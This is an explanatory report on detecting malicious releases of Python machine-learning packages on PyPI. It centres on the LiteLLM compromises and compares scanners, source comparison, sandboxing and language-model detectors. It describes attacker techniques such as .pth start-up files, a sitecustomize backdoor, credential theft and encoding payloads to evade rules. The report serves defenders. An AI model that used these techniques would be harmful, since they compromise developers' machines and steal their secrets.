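# Detecting and removing malicious releases of machine-learning packages

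## How a malicious release reaches a machine-learning system

Machine-learning software consists mostly of code that other people wrote. A program that trains or runs a model typically relies on dozens of packages, which are bundles of reusable code that an installer downloads from a public registry. For Python, the main language of the field, the default registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI) and the usual installer is pip. Anyone can upload to PyPI, including attackers. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files, or over 10,000 files a day. An attacker who gets a harmful file onto PyPI under a name that people install doesn't need to break into their machines, because the installers on those machines will download it.

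### What an installer fetches

A project is a piece of software with a unique name in the registry. A release is one numbered version of that project, made up of one or more downloadable files. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* distinguishes two main kinds of file by what the installer has to do with them. For a wheel, the installer only moves the contents to the right place. A source distribution must first be built, and the build can run code that came with the package. One release may include several wheels because compiled code differs between operating systems, so a defender who has checked one file has not necessarily checked the whole release.

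Suppose a team is building a customer-service chatbot on a hypothetical package named chatdesk. The team can request chatdesk with no version, with a range (`chatdesk>=2.0`), or with one exact version (`chatdesk==2.0`), which is called a pin. In all three cases, pip installs the latest version that satisfies the request, according to its documentation. A machine that already has a suitable version keeps it unless someone asks for an upgrade. New releases therefore go first to fresh environments, such as a new laptop, a rebuilt container image or an automated test that starts with no packages installed.

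Pinning a package does not fix the versions of its dependencies. Suppose chatdesk requires another invented package, modelroute, in version 1.4 or later. According to pip's *Dependency Resolution*, pip tries the most recent version of each dependency first and an older one only when two requirements conflict. If an attacker publishes modelroute 1.9.1 this morning, the team's next fresh install will include it, even though the team has pinned chatdesk and may never have heard of modelroute. A lock file prevents this by recording an exact version of every package, direct or indirect, along with a hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents that reveals any substitution.

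In March 2026, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch received a malicious release without typing an install command. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* traces the infection to a code editor, Cursor, which automatically launched a small local server that provides tools to AI assistants. The server depended on LiteLLM, a library that sends requests to many language-model providers through one interface. Nobody had pinned the version, so the launcher downloaded the newest release, which attackers had uploaded minutes earlier.

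### New names and compromised releases

Many attackers create a project under a name that someone will mistype or expect to exist. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026), a paper on detecting such malware, analyzes a package named ethereim, one letter away from the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It also notes that a mass upload of lookalikes in March 2024 forced PyPI to temporarily suspend new package uploads. Attackers can also copy the name of a company's private package. When a user adds a private registry alongside PyPI, pip searches both without giving either priority and takes the best version number it finds, so it can install a public impostor instead of the genuine package.

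A compromised release is a malicious version of a project that people already trust. In December 2024, attackers exploited a weakness in the automated build of ultralytics, the official package for a popular object detector, to add cryptocurrency-mining code. In 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM in March and October, and mistralai, the Python library of the model developer Mistral AI, in May.

Most malware on PyPI is still published under new project names, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which covers the attack on LiteLLM. But people have to install a lookalike package by mistake, whereas a compromised release of an existing project starts being downloaded immediately, because thousands of scripts already request the project by name and accept the newest version. Toda and Mori mention a credential-stealing package that was downloaded 37,100 times between its appearance on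 PyPI in March 2021 and its discovery in November 2024. The compromised LiteLLM versions of March 2026 were downloaded more than 119,000 times in under three hours.

PyPI used downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions to estimate what share of installs don't pin a version. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute. Downloads of the malicious versions ran at a little under half that rate, so PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of installs were taking the latest version. This estimate is rough because the normal rate is a weekly average. The attack fell on a Tuesday, when traffic was probably above that average, so the unpinned share was probably smaller.

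A project's name and reputation are little help in detecting a compromised release. PyPI automatically flags likely lookalike names when somebody creates a project, but a new version of an existing project has no new name to check. The project's age, download count and well-known maintainers are also genuine. A defender has to judge the release by its files, its behaviour and how it was published.

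Attackers usually gain the ability to publish by exploiting a weak release process or stealing credentials. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware on developers' machines collects their publishing tokens, attackers use the tokens to compromise more projects, and those projects infect more developers. The March attack on LiteLLM began this way, with a token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build system. A slow takedown can therefore lead to more compromised projects, since any machine infected in the meantime may hold another project's token.

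### Three moments when package code runs

A downloaded file does nothing until some of its code runs, and there are three points at which that can happen.

Installing a source distribution can run code during the build step. The install script in ethereim checked whether it was on a Windows machine, then decrypted and executed a hidden instruction that fetched more code from the web. This happened even if the victim never used the package. Installing a wheel involves no build step, so an attacker cannot run code this way.

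Python code in a package normally runs when a program loads the package with an `import` statement. The malware in mistralai 2.4.6 worked this way, so LiteLLM (2026) told its users that the malware would not have run in LiteLLM, which never imports that library.

Whenever Python starts, it reads configuration files from the directory where packages are installed. Files ending in `.pth` mainly list extra places to look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. According to the documentation for Python's *site* module, these lines run at every start, whether or not a program uses the package. Python 3.15 deprecates these lines and introduces `.start` files for the same job, so defenders will have to check both kinds of file for some years.

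The two malicious LiteLLM versions released in March differed in what triggered their payload. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains that version 1.82.7 ran it when a program imported one particular file, while 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file that ran it whenever Python started. PyPI's report loosely describes the malware as running on install. The trigger also affects the clean-up. The October release also used start-up files, and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade press, reports the project's advice that victims should not use pip first, because pip is a Python program and starting it would run the malware again.

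Toda and Mori cite an earlier study in which 87.6% of malicious packages ran their payload at installation or import. A scanner that reads only the files usually run at those times will therefore catch most malicious packages, but it would overlook start-up files, which the attackers used in both LiteLLM incidents.

### Why attackers want machine-learning machines

A machine that calls a commercial language model stores a key, and the provider bills the key's owner no matter who uses it. A machine that trains models often also stores credentials for rented cloud hardware. Software like LiteLLM keeps many such secrets in one place because it relays requests between an organisation and its model providers.

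LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious March versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), tokens for Kubernetes (a system that manages clusters of machines) and environment variables, where programs commonly keep their keys. By October, the malware also searched for the login files of AI coding tools, including Codex, Claude and Cursor, and the provider credentials that LiteLLM stores in its database, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), citing the security firm Wiz, reports that within about four and a half hours attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

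Many teams make attackers' work easier by using automated systems that build a fresh environment for each test or deployment and install the newest package versions. LiteLLM said those at risk in March included anyone who had built a container image during the attack without pinning the version, and anyone who had received the library indirectly through an agent framework or a similar tool. Users of LiteLLM's official image were not affected, because that image pins its dependencies.

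### Who can act, and what an upload proves

Four groups can act against a malicious release. A project's maintainers can delete the release or yank it, which tells installers to skip it unless a user asks for that exact version. PyPI's administrators can quarantine the whole project, making it uninstallable while they investigate. Security companies and independent researchers run scanners that examine new uploads, and they report what they find. PyPI, which was receiving 700 to 800 new projects a day by spring 2026, relies heavily on these reports. Users can also report malicious releases, and they are sometimes the first to notice one. The FutureSearch engineer became suspicious because a bug in the March malware made it launch copies of itself until the computer froze. PyPI received 13 reports from users about that attack.

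A package's file on PyPI is uploaded separately from its public source code, and PyPI does not require the two to match. Users who want to check a package often read the source code on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep it, but that code may differ from the file they install. When FutureSearch (2026) disclosed the March attack, it noted that LiteLLM's GitHub repository had no tag or release for version 1.82.8, and the attackers appeared to have uploaded the file straight to PyPI. In October the attackers made LiteLLM's build system take its code from a lookalike repository, whose owner's name differed from the real one by one hyphen, while the official source for that version stayed clean.

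Two newer features help to establish where a file came from. Trusted publishing lets a maintainer authorise a particular automated build service to upload releases with short-lived credentials instead of a permanent token that someone could steal. The service can also attach an attestation, a signed statement that ties the file to the repository, workflow and commit that produced it (PyPI, 2024). An attestation is evidence only of origin, and PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns users not to treat a valid signature as proof that the code is safe.

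LiteLLM said that in October its own pipeline, which by then used trusted publishing, "built, signed and published" the malicious release, so an attestation is weak evidence that a release is safe. A missing attestation is also weak evidence that a release is malicious, since only 17% of uploads in the year to December 2025 had one. A change in how a project publishes is stronger evidence. If a project has always published from one repository, and a new release comes from another or has no attestation, somebody should look at it before installing.

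### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the upload of a malicious release until installers can no longer fetch it from the registry. Five events mark its course:

- **Upload:** the malicious file becomes available on the registry.
- **First detection:** a scanner or a person first identifies the release as suspicious.
- **First report:** someone first tells the registry.
- **Quarantine:** administrators, or an automatic rule, make the project uninstallable.
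- **Removal:** a maintainer or administrator deletes the release.

Detection and reporting need separate entries because a long time can pass between them. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) states that the company's tools flagged the March versions within seconds of publication. PyPI dates the first report it received to 1 hour 19 minutes after upload. Sonatype is describing its own product, but if this is right, more than an hour passed between detection and the first report to PyPI.

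Here is how the intervals add up for the invented modelroute 1.9.1:

| Time | Event | Minutes since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | An attacker uploads the release | – |
| 09:05 | An outside scanner flags it | 5 |
| 09:45 | A researcher confirms the find and reports it | 40 |
| 10:50 | PyPI quarantines the project | 65 |
| 13:00 | An administrator deletes the release | 130 |

The exposure window is 5 + 40 + 65 = 110 minutes. The last 130 minutes do not count because quarantine had already stopped new installs. If PyPI had skipped quarantine and deleted the release at 13:00, the window would have been four hours. Yanking the release would not have closed the window, because anyone who had pinned version 1.9.1 could still have installed it.

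Suppose that 40 installs a minute take the newest version of modelroute. Over 110 minutes, that is 4,400 installs of the malicious release. A scanner that flagged the file at the instant of upload would have prevented 200 of them. Reporting the find immediately would have prevented 1,600, and quarantining the release immediately after the report would have prevented 2,600.

A malicious release can still do damage after PyPI removes it. Installers keep local copies of what they download, and a container image built at 10:00 still contains modelroute 1.9.1 the next day. The FutureSearch engineer eventually found the malicious LiteLLM package in an installer's local cache.

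## Scanning a release's files and comparing them with the source code

In the modelroute example, an outside scanner flagged the malicious release five minutes after upload. Scanners can work that fast because they usually begin with static analysis, which examines a package's files without running them. Some static checks search for code that resembles known malware. Others compare the release with something it should match, such as the previous version or the public source code. Comparison matters most for compromised releases, in which nearly all the code is genuine.

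### From the upload feed to an unpacked archive

A scanner first has to find new releases, which PyPI lists in feeds of new uploads. Baguelin (2023), in *The Snake is in the Grass*, described how the monitoring company Datadog used these feeds. One program read the feed and queued each new package, and another scanned the queued packages, 3,000 to 5,000 a day. The sample feed entry in his slides is for a newly created project. To catch compromised releases of existing projects, a scanner must also follow their new versions.

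The scanner then downloads the release and unpacks it. Unpacking is risky because an attacker can craft an archive that writes files outside the intended folder or expands until it fills the disk. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026), outsiders have reported several flaws in GuardDog, the company's open-source scanner, that could have let a malicious package take over the machine scanning it. GuardDog now unpacks and scans packages in a sandbox with no network access. It also sets default limits of 2 GB of unpacked data, 100,000 files and a compression ratio of 100 to 1, according to PyPI's *GuardDog* page.

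### PyPI's checks on the archive format

Scanning achieves little if the installer unpacks different files from the ones scanned. A wheel is a ZIP archive, which lists its contents both in a central directory at the end and in a header before each stored file. If the two disagree, one program may follow the directory while another follows the headers. In 2025, researchers found that uv, a popular installer, unpacked some archives differently from tools that use Python's ZIP module. An attacker could have exploited this to show reviewers harmless files from a package while uv installed malicious ones. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone did so on PyPI.

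PyPI now rejects ZIP archives with duplicate file names, mismatched headers or extra data after the end. It also announced that from February 2026 it would reject any wheel whose contents did not match its RECORD, the list of files and hashes included in every wheel. Installers were already supposed to make this check under the packaging standard, but most skipped it. These rules cause little trouble for honest maintainers. Among the 15,000 most downloaded projects, 13,468 publish wheels, and only eight of those had any problem with the ZIP format or RECORD.

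Source distributions are tar archives, and PyPI's *Archive Formats* page requires them to use one particular variant of that format. William Woodruff, writing on PyPI's blog, expects further checks of this kind. PyPI also stops anyone from adding files to a release after 14 days, as its post *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains. Before this rule, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious wheel to a version that people had pinned years ago. The rule also helps scanners, since a release's list of files can no longer grow after that period.

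These checks make it more likely that every tool will unpack the same files. PyPI does not use them to judge what the code in those files does, so a credential stealer in a well-formed archive passes them all. PyPI describes itself on its project pages as "not a service for auditing" packages.

### Pattern rules and GuardDog

The simplest way to examine unpacked code is to search it for patterns found in earlier malware. The open-source tool GuardDog started in 2022 with Semgrep and added YARA in 2024, both of which are also open source. Semgrep analyses the structure of the code, so a rule can detect a program that reads environment variables and sends them to a remote server, an example given in the Open Source Security Foundation's post *GuardDog*. YARA searches for combinations of text or bytes, such as a long encoded string.

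In June 2026, Datadog dropped Semgrep and moved its rules to YARA. Semgrep used a lot of memory on large files and was slow on packages with many files. Datadog had also tailored its Semgrep rules too closely to particular samples, which made new malware harder to identify.

Older versions of GuardDog listed every match and left the user to work out what each one meant. Version 3 uses one set of rules for capabilities, which are things the code can do, and another for signs of bad intent. Suppose a file in chatdesk makes network requests. A chatbot library has to do that, so on its own this is only a capability. If the same file also contains the names of files where people keep their SSH keys, GuardDog combines the two matches into a risk. The two matches count for less if they are in different files.

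GuardDog then gives the package a score from 0 to 10. The severity of the worst finding and how typical the matched code is of malware each count for 30% of the score. How sophisticated the attack looks and how many of its stages are present, from first execution to sending data out, each count for 20%. Version 3.2 treats only scores above 7.5 as high risk. Datadog Security Labs reports a score of 10 for litellm 1.82.7, one of the compromised releases of March 2026. But Datadog published that score three months after the attack, so although it is evidence that the rules fit a known sample, it doesn't show that they would have caught the release on the day.

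GuardDog also checks the package's metadata for names that resemble those of popular projects and for suspiciously high version numbers, which may be an attempt to outrank a company's private package. An empty description was one of the warning signs that led Datadog Security Labs to a malicious package during routine checks. Another rule flags a release that adds a dependency with a risk score of at least 5.

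Attackers can evade pattern rules by encoding or scrambling the telltale parts of their code, so the scanner can match only the decoding step. They can also leave the payload out of the package and download it later. One file in litellm 1.107.0, the compromised release of October 2026, fetched new code from a server every hour, and no scan of the package could have examined that code.

### MalGuard, a trained classifier

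Someone has to write each pattern rule by hand, whereas a classifier learns from labelled examples of malicious and harmless packages. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MALGUARD*, wanted a classifier that needed little enough computing power to run on every new upload. They first chose the features by hand, which took three master's students more than a week and produced a list of 132. MalGuard automates most of that work.

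Its features are APIs, the named functions that a program calls. One example is `subprocess.Popen`, which starts another program. For each malicious package in their collection, Gao and colleagues drew a call graph, in which every API is a point and every call is a line between two points. They then calculated how central each API was, using four measures. The simplest is degree centrality:

C(v) = deg(v) / (N − 1)

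Here deg(v) is the number of connections API v has, and N is the number of APIs in the graph. An API with three connections in a graph of 20 scores 3/19, or about 0.16. Many malicious packages are short scripts in which no API calls another, so every score would be zero. The researchers therefore added 1 to all scores so that unconnected APIs still count.

To choose which APIs to check, MalGuard averages each API's score over all the malicious packages, keeps the top 500 and uses GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, to identify those an attacker could misuse. This step removed functions such as `print` and `int`, leaving between 135 and 294 APIs, depending on the measure. To classify a new package, MalGuard calculates its scores on these APIs and passes them to a classifier trained on the labelled examples. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, performed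 best. The language model is used only to filter the list of APIs, so MalGuard doesn't need to run it when scanning a package.

The language model's filtering did not clearly improve accuracy. With the random forest, the unfiltered list of 500 did better on three of the four measures. But the language model also wrote a short description of how an attacker might misuse each API, and MalGuard shows these descriptions to the reviewer with the relevant lines of code. Twenty-four volunteers with experience in software engineering or security gave the explanations average ratings of at least 3.5 out of 5.

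The team used 9,664 malicious packages and 10,000 popular ones that had been on PyPI for more than 90 days and had over 1,000 downloads. They trained the tool on a random 80% of these packages and tested it on the rest. Precision is the share of flagged packages that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious packages that the tool flags.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MalGuard | 99.6% | 98.4% |
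| EA4MP, which fine-tunes a small language model | 99.1% | 95.4% |
| GuardDog, before version 3 | 95.6% | 82.6% |
| VirusTotal, an online file-scanning service | 95.2% | 80.6% |

The simpler models are also much faster. In the preliminary study with the 132 hand-picked features, a random forest took less than a second to prepare each package and about one second to train, while EA4MP took more than six seconds per package and over eight hours to train. Gao and colleagues say that MalGuard is fast enough to retrain every day with newly discovered malware.

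These models need frequent retraining because their accuracy falls quickly as malware changes. When the team trained a random forest only on packages from 2021 and 2022, it caught 82% of the malicious packages from those years, 59% of those from 2023 and 52% of those from 2024. This experiment used hand-picked features rather than MalGuard's, but it suggests that 98% is too optimistic for new malware. A random split can also put near-copies of the same malware in both the training and test sets. Datadog found so many near-copies in its collection of 27,000 malicious packages that it groups similar ones before choosing a test sample.

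The team also ran MalGuard on 64,348 live uploads collected from PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025, and it flagged 144. Reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious, and PyPI removed 109 of them. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were demos that users had uploaded as tests and 6 were pranks. About one alert in five was wrong, compared with one in 250 on the test set, where half the packages were malicious. The reviewers checked only flagged packages, so the number of malicious packages MalGuard missed is unknown.

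Compromised releases are probably harder for MalGuard to detect than these results suggest. The malicious packages in its dataset contain about four Python files on average, whereas a compromised release may be a large genuine library with a few bad files. In a graph of 20,000 nodes, an API with three connections has a degree centrality of only 0.00015. Gao and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by adding harmless files to each malicious package. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed above 91% with up to five added files and above 84% with up to ten. But they retrained the models on the altered packages first, and a library such as LiteLLM contains far more than ten files.

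### Comparing a release with its previous version and its source

A defender can compare two sets of files without knowing what the malware looks like. Comparing a release with the previous version requires only the files on PyPI. An ordinary update may change hundreds of files, so the scanner has to flag changes that rarely have an innocent explanation, such as a new start-up file or an unfamiliar dependency. An attacker who controls a project for long enough could evade this comparison by spreading the changes over several releases.

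A release's files can also be compared with its source code. Maintainers normally tag the exact state of the code from which they built each version. Gao and colleagues cite LastPyMile, a research tool that looks for differences between a package and its repository. GuardDog also has a rule for such differences, but the sample configuration for automated checks in its documentation turns it off. One plausible reason is that legitimate packages often differ from their source too.

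The ideal test would be to rebuild the package from the tagged source and check whether the result is identical, byte for byte. But two builds of the same code often differ even when neither has been tampered with. Alpha-Omega (2025), an open-source security initiative, lists some of the causes: the order of files in the archive, the clock, the user's name, tool versions and compression settings. Maintainers can control for all of these, and a build that always gives the same result is called reproducible. However, PyPI has no defined way to carry out reproducible builds (Cannon, 2026, *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*).

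It is more practical to compare the files inside the archive one at a time than to compare the archive as a whole. Builds usually copy Python files into a wheel unchanged, so their hashes should match those in the repository. The scanner can also list any file in the wheel that has no counterpart in the source. Compiled files still need another check.

Since November 2026, PyPI has also compared how successive releases reached the registry. It displays a warning when a release's attestations, the signed statements of a file's origin, look unusual or conflict with the project's history (PyPI, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026), the triggers include a release from a different repository or workflow than before, a release with attestations for only some of its files, and a project that stops providing attestations.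 The cause may be harmless, such as an organisation renaming itself or moving its code.

### What these checks would have found in litellm 1.107.0

The October attack on LiteLLM is a good test of these methods because the attackers did not change the library's own code. Singh's analysis for the security company SafeDep, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026), found a single added line, `data = "cook"`, in the build settings of the source distribution. This line makes maturin, LiteLLM's build tool, copy a folder named `cook` into the wheel. On the user's machine, pip then places the folder's contents directly in the directory where it installs packages.

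All seven wheels contained three files from this folder. The first, `cook.pth`, was a 12-byte start-up file that loaded the second, `cook.py`, an encoded credential stealer. The third, `sitecustomize.py`, was a backdoor with a filename that Python automatically looks for when it starts. The attackers left the folder out of the source distribution, where the added line was the only sign of it. LiteLLM's public repository contained neither the line nor the folder.

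The tag did not match either. It pointed to a commit, or saved state of the code, whose settings already gave the version as 1.108.0. Singh compared file hashes and found that the source distribution came closest to a later commit, with edits to five files. Four of the edits added the same harmless line, which also appears in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. The fifth was the malicious build setting. A scanner that required an exact match would have flagged this release, but it would also have flagged earlier, clean versions of LiteLLM, so a reviewer might have learned to ignore its warnings.

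PyPI accepted the release, so its format checks did not stop it. The other entries below are inferences from the contents of the files.

| Check | What it would have found | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Project name and age | A genuine, well-known project | No |
| PyPI's format checks | Valid wheels, with the three files listed in RECORD | No |
| Valid signature | A release signed by LiteLLM's own pipeline | No |
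| Pattern rules on the source distribution | One unfamiliar build setting | Probably not |
| Pattern rules on a wheel | A start-up file and code that decodes and runs hidden code | Probably |
| Comparison with version 1.106.2 | Three new files, two of which run whenever Python starts | Yes |
| Comparison of a wheel with the public source | Three files with no counterpart | Yes |
| Comparison of the source distribution with the tag | A different commit and an added build setting | Yes, along with harmless differences |

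Pattern rules can only detect malicious code in files that the scanner opens. According to its documentation, GuardDog downloads source archives for PyPI packages, and its pattern search skips `.toml` files by default. With those settings, the search would not have checked the three files in the wheels or the malicious build setting, which was a line added to a `.toml` file.

At least one automated scanner missed the malware. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malware, describes the credential stealer in detail. It also includes a later report from Amazon Inspector, Amazon's scanning service, which found nothing malicious in 1.107.0. That finding would make sense if Amazon had scanned only the source distribution. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that several other companies identified the attack within six minutes of publication.

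Even a simple comparison with the official repository would have caught the March attack, because the malicious versions had no matching release there. The October attack did have a tag, so a scanner that checked only for a tag would have missed it.

PyPI's new warnings might not have helped in October either, had they been available. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM was publishing from a private repository and that the attackers altered the release workflow there, in which case the publisher's identity would have stayed the same. But according to Help Net Security, the build records of LiteLLM's container image named the lookalike repository as the source, so automatically comparing that name with the expected one would have caught the extra hyphen.

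### Why machine-learning packages are harder to scan

Gao and colleagues do not report separate results for machine-learning packages, so the claim that these packages are harder to scan is largely inferred from how the tools work.

Machine-learning libraries contain a lot of compiled code, because Python alone is too slow for heavy numerical work. Rules written for Python source, and call graphs built from it, are of little use on compiled files. Gao and colleagues note that some attackers already hide their code in binary files, and that finding it takes reverse engineering. Without reproducible builds, a defender can't simply compile the source and compare the result with the released file. The largest packages with code for graphics processors may also exceed GuardDog's default limit of 2 GB, and raising the limit makes every scan use more computing resources.

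Some packages compile part of their code during installation to suit the user's graphics processor and drivers. Their install scripts may read environment variables, start a compiler or download a ready-made binary, and malware does these things too. In the malicious packages that Gao and colleagues studied, `subprocess.Popen`, `os.getenv` and `install.run` were among the ten most central APIs by one measure. Some evidence suggests that harmless uses of such functions cause false alarms. GuardDog wrongly flagged GACF 1.0.1, a benign package that copied environment variables, started other programs and created folders. MalGuard wrongly flagged py-sourcemap 0.1.14, which read files, made web requests and ran installation commands.

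Software that connects to commercial language models has to read a secret key and send it over the network to log in to the provider. A credential stealer does much the same, but sends the data to the attacker. A rule that flags any program combining these two steps would also flag LiteLLM's legitimate releases, so the scanner also has to check whether the destination is normal.

Encoded data is common in legitimate packages too. A library may include a compressed vocabulary for splitting text into tokens, or sample images stored as text. GuardDog's pattern search reduces false alarms by skipping many file types that usually hold data, including `.json`, `.csv` and `.txt`. An attacker could hide a payload in one of these files, and the scanner would then have to detect the Python code that decodes it.

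Packages often leave out the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and download them from another site when somebody first uses the model. A static scanner can detect the download instruction, but the file at that address can change after the scan. Some weight files, particularly those in Python's pickle format, can also run code when a program loads them. A team that pins its packages but always fetches the latest weights is therefore still exposed to malicious code. It should also record the hash of the weights and check it before loading them.

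## Running packages in a sandbox and having language models read them

Static checks can miss code that is scrambled or downloaded later. A defender can learn more by running the release on an isolated machine and recording what it does, which is called dynamic analysis. A defender can also ask a language model what the code is for. Both methods usually take longer than pattern rules, so many scanning systems use them only on releases that already look suspicious.

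### Recording what a package does

A sandbox is an isolated machine that holds nothing worth stealing and that the analyst discards after the test. A program installs the package there, imports it, and logs the files the package reads, the programs it starts and the network addresses it contacts.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has built a public system of this kind, called *Package Analysis*. According to its documentation, the system watches registries for new packages and runs each one in a sandboxed container. It uses the tool strace to log system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. The system also captures network traffic and stores the results in a public database.

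Brown and Wheeler (2022) reported in *Introducing Package Analysis* that the system had found more than 200 malicious packages in one month on PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript registry. These were easy to detect because most ran a short, undisguised script at installation that sent out a few details, such as the machine's name. Researchers seeking bug bounties probably wrote most of them.

Harmless packages also open files and connect to the internet, so a log of these actions is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. SafeDep's *Catching the Silent Threat* notes that every installation makes network connections, if only to the registry, so analysts have to look for outliers. For a new version of an existing project, the previous version is a closer comparison. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares the two versions as one particular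 program would use them.

Preflight first finds which of the package's functions the program refers to. A language model, gpt-5.4-mini, then writes a short script that calls those functions. Preflight runs the script with the old and the new version and computes the difference:

Δ = F(new) \ F(old)

F is the set of behaviours in each recording, such as addresses contacted, programs started and sensitive settings read. The backslash removes everything both versions do. If chatdesk 2.0 contacts only its model provider, while chatdesk 2.1 also contacts an unfamiliar address and starts a download program, Δ contains the address and the program but not the provider. Preflight rates a release as malicious if it finds two or more critical behaviours, suspicious if it finds one, and clean if it finds none, unless a static scan found something critical.

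Jandali and colleagues tested Preflight on malicious releases of four projects. It rated the ultralytics, ctx and DurableTask releases malicious. For litellm 1.82.7, the result depended on which program was using the library. Preflight found 14 critical behaviours when the program used LiteLLM's proxy server. It found none and rated the release clean when the program only sent requests to a model, because the payload was in a part of the library that this program never used. That verdict may be good enough for the program's owner, but a registry has to protect everyone who installs the release.

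The DurableTask result is weaker than it looks because Preflight had no clean earlier version for comparison, and two of the three addresses it counted belonged to the sandbox's own network. Without those two, its rules would have rated the release only suspicious. Preflight raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages related to AI and data science, but with a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 3%.

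### What a sandbox misses

A sandbox records only the code that runs during the test. When Jandali and colleagues repeated the ultralytics and ctx tests with a script that merely imported the package, Preflight rated both malicious releases clean. Installing and importing a package is enough to expose most malware published under new names. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, found that 94.4% of the malicious packages they discovered on PyPI attacked at installation and another 4.2% at import. But the payload in a compromised release can run later, as in the ultralytics attack, where it ran only when a program created a model.

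Malware may also act only in a particular environment. The install script in ethereim acted only on Windows, so a Linux sandbox would have recorded a harmless installation. Toda and Mori note that some payloads delay their start, so a short test can miss them. Analysts can test on more operating systems and for longer, but each addition increases the computing time needed per package.

The sandbox's precautions can also hide behaviour. Preflight redirects outgoing connections to a dead end, so DurableTask's downloader looked up its server but never reached the later steps the researchers expected, which were writing a file and starting another program.

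Machine-learning packages are probably even harder to run in a sandbox. A library that expects a graphics processor (GPU) may stop with an error or switch to different code on a machine without one, and renting a GPU for every test is expensive. Large downloads of model weights are also a problem, because blocking them may stop the program before it reaches the malicious code, while allowing them makes the test longer and gives the malware a working internet connection.

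### From a single prompt to a team of agents

The simplest way to use a language model is to put a file into a prompt and ask whether the code is malicious. Unlike a pattern rule, a model can consider the code's purpose. Guo and colleagues compare two packages that both encode data and make a web request. The harmless gen_wrappers 0.7.1 fetches an image from a server on the same machine and encodes it, while the malicious gmgeoip 0.0.2 encodes the machine's list of user accounts and sends it to an outside address. GuardDog and two other rule-based scanners wrongly flagged gen_wrappers.

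Some tools also give the model reference material. *IntelGuard*, which *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) surveys, draws on a knowledge base made from more than 8,000 threat reports and has the model check whether the code's behaviour matches the package's stated purpose.

A model given a single prompt has only the text in that prompt, so if a file contains an encrypted command, the model may detect that something is hidden but be unable to identify it. An agent is a language model that can use tools and choose its next step based on the results. Toda and Mori's system, CHASE, uses several agents. A supervisor, running on the open model Qwen3 32B, plans the investigation. Two workers run on the smaller Qwen3 8B. One decodes hidden code, and the other fetches files from the web and checks the reputation of addresses.

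When CHASE analysed a package named libstrreplacecpu, the first worker agent decoded a hidden command and found a Dropbox link. The supervisor revised its plan and passed the link to the second worker, which found that seven security vendors had flagged it. Each worker receives only the information it needs for its task, so that one worker's mistake is less likely to affect the other agents. Ordinary software handles long random strings such as file hashes, because language models tend to garble them.

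Toda and Mori tested CHASE on 500 malicious packages and 2,500 harmless ones added to PyPI between July and September 2025. On the first run, it caught 492 of the malicious packages, and the other eight hit a 20-minute time limit. It finished 2,475 of the harmless packages and wrongly flagged two of them as malicious because their code was insecure. It correctly classified every package that had timed out within three attempts.

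On the same packages, MalGuard had a recall of 92.2% and GuardDog had 85.4%. MalGuard's recall was about six percentage points higher in its developers' own test, which is another sign that scanners do worse on unfamiliar data.

CHASE reads only a package's install script, its main `__init__.py` file and the files that `__init__.py` imports, so it would have missed the start-up files in October's litellm 1.107.0. Its reports also need checking, because three security professionals who reviewed reports on three packages found that CHASE tended to exaggerate the risks in harmless code.

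### PyGuard and its field trial

Guo and colleagues built their scanner, PyGuard, from what earlier scanners got right and wrong. They ran four rule-based scanners on 18,137 packages and collected the code they flagged, rightly or wrongly, along with known malicious code. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote each piece as a sequence of simple actions, such as "create socket" or "send HTTP post". An algorithm then searched for sequences that distinguish malicious code from harmless code, and the team kept 304. Of these, 278 occurred in only one of the two groups, and the other 26 were much more common in one than in the other.

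To check a new package, PyGuard converts its sensitive code into the same kind of sequence. It flags the package if the code matches any purely malicious pattern, and clears the code if it matches only harmless ones. In unclear cases, it gives a language model the code, the most similar known malicious and harmless examples, and rules for telling them apart. Under one rule, encoding system files suggests theft, while encoding a user's documents is normal.

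PyGuard raised two false alarms and missed 19 malicious packages among the 4,757 packages held back for testing. Eight of the 19 contained no malicious code themselves but relied on a malicious dependency, six installed code from elsewhere at run time, and five hid the payload in non-Python files.

The stored patterns helped most with disguised code. On packages that the researchers had scrambled, GPT-4.1 alone was right 68.6% of the time and PyGuard 98.3%. The choice of model mattered less. On a set of newer packages, PyGuard's accuracy was 97.4% with GPT-4.1, 97.7% with the open model DeepSeek-V3 and 95.2% with the much smaller Qwen3 8B.

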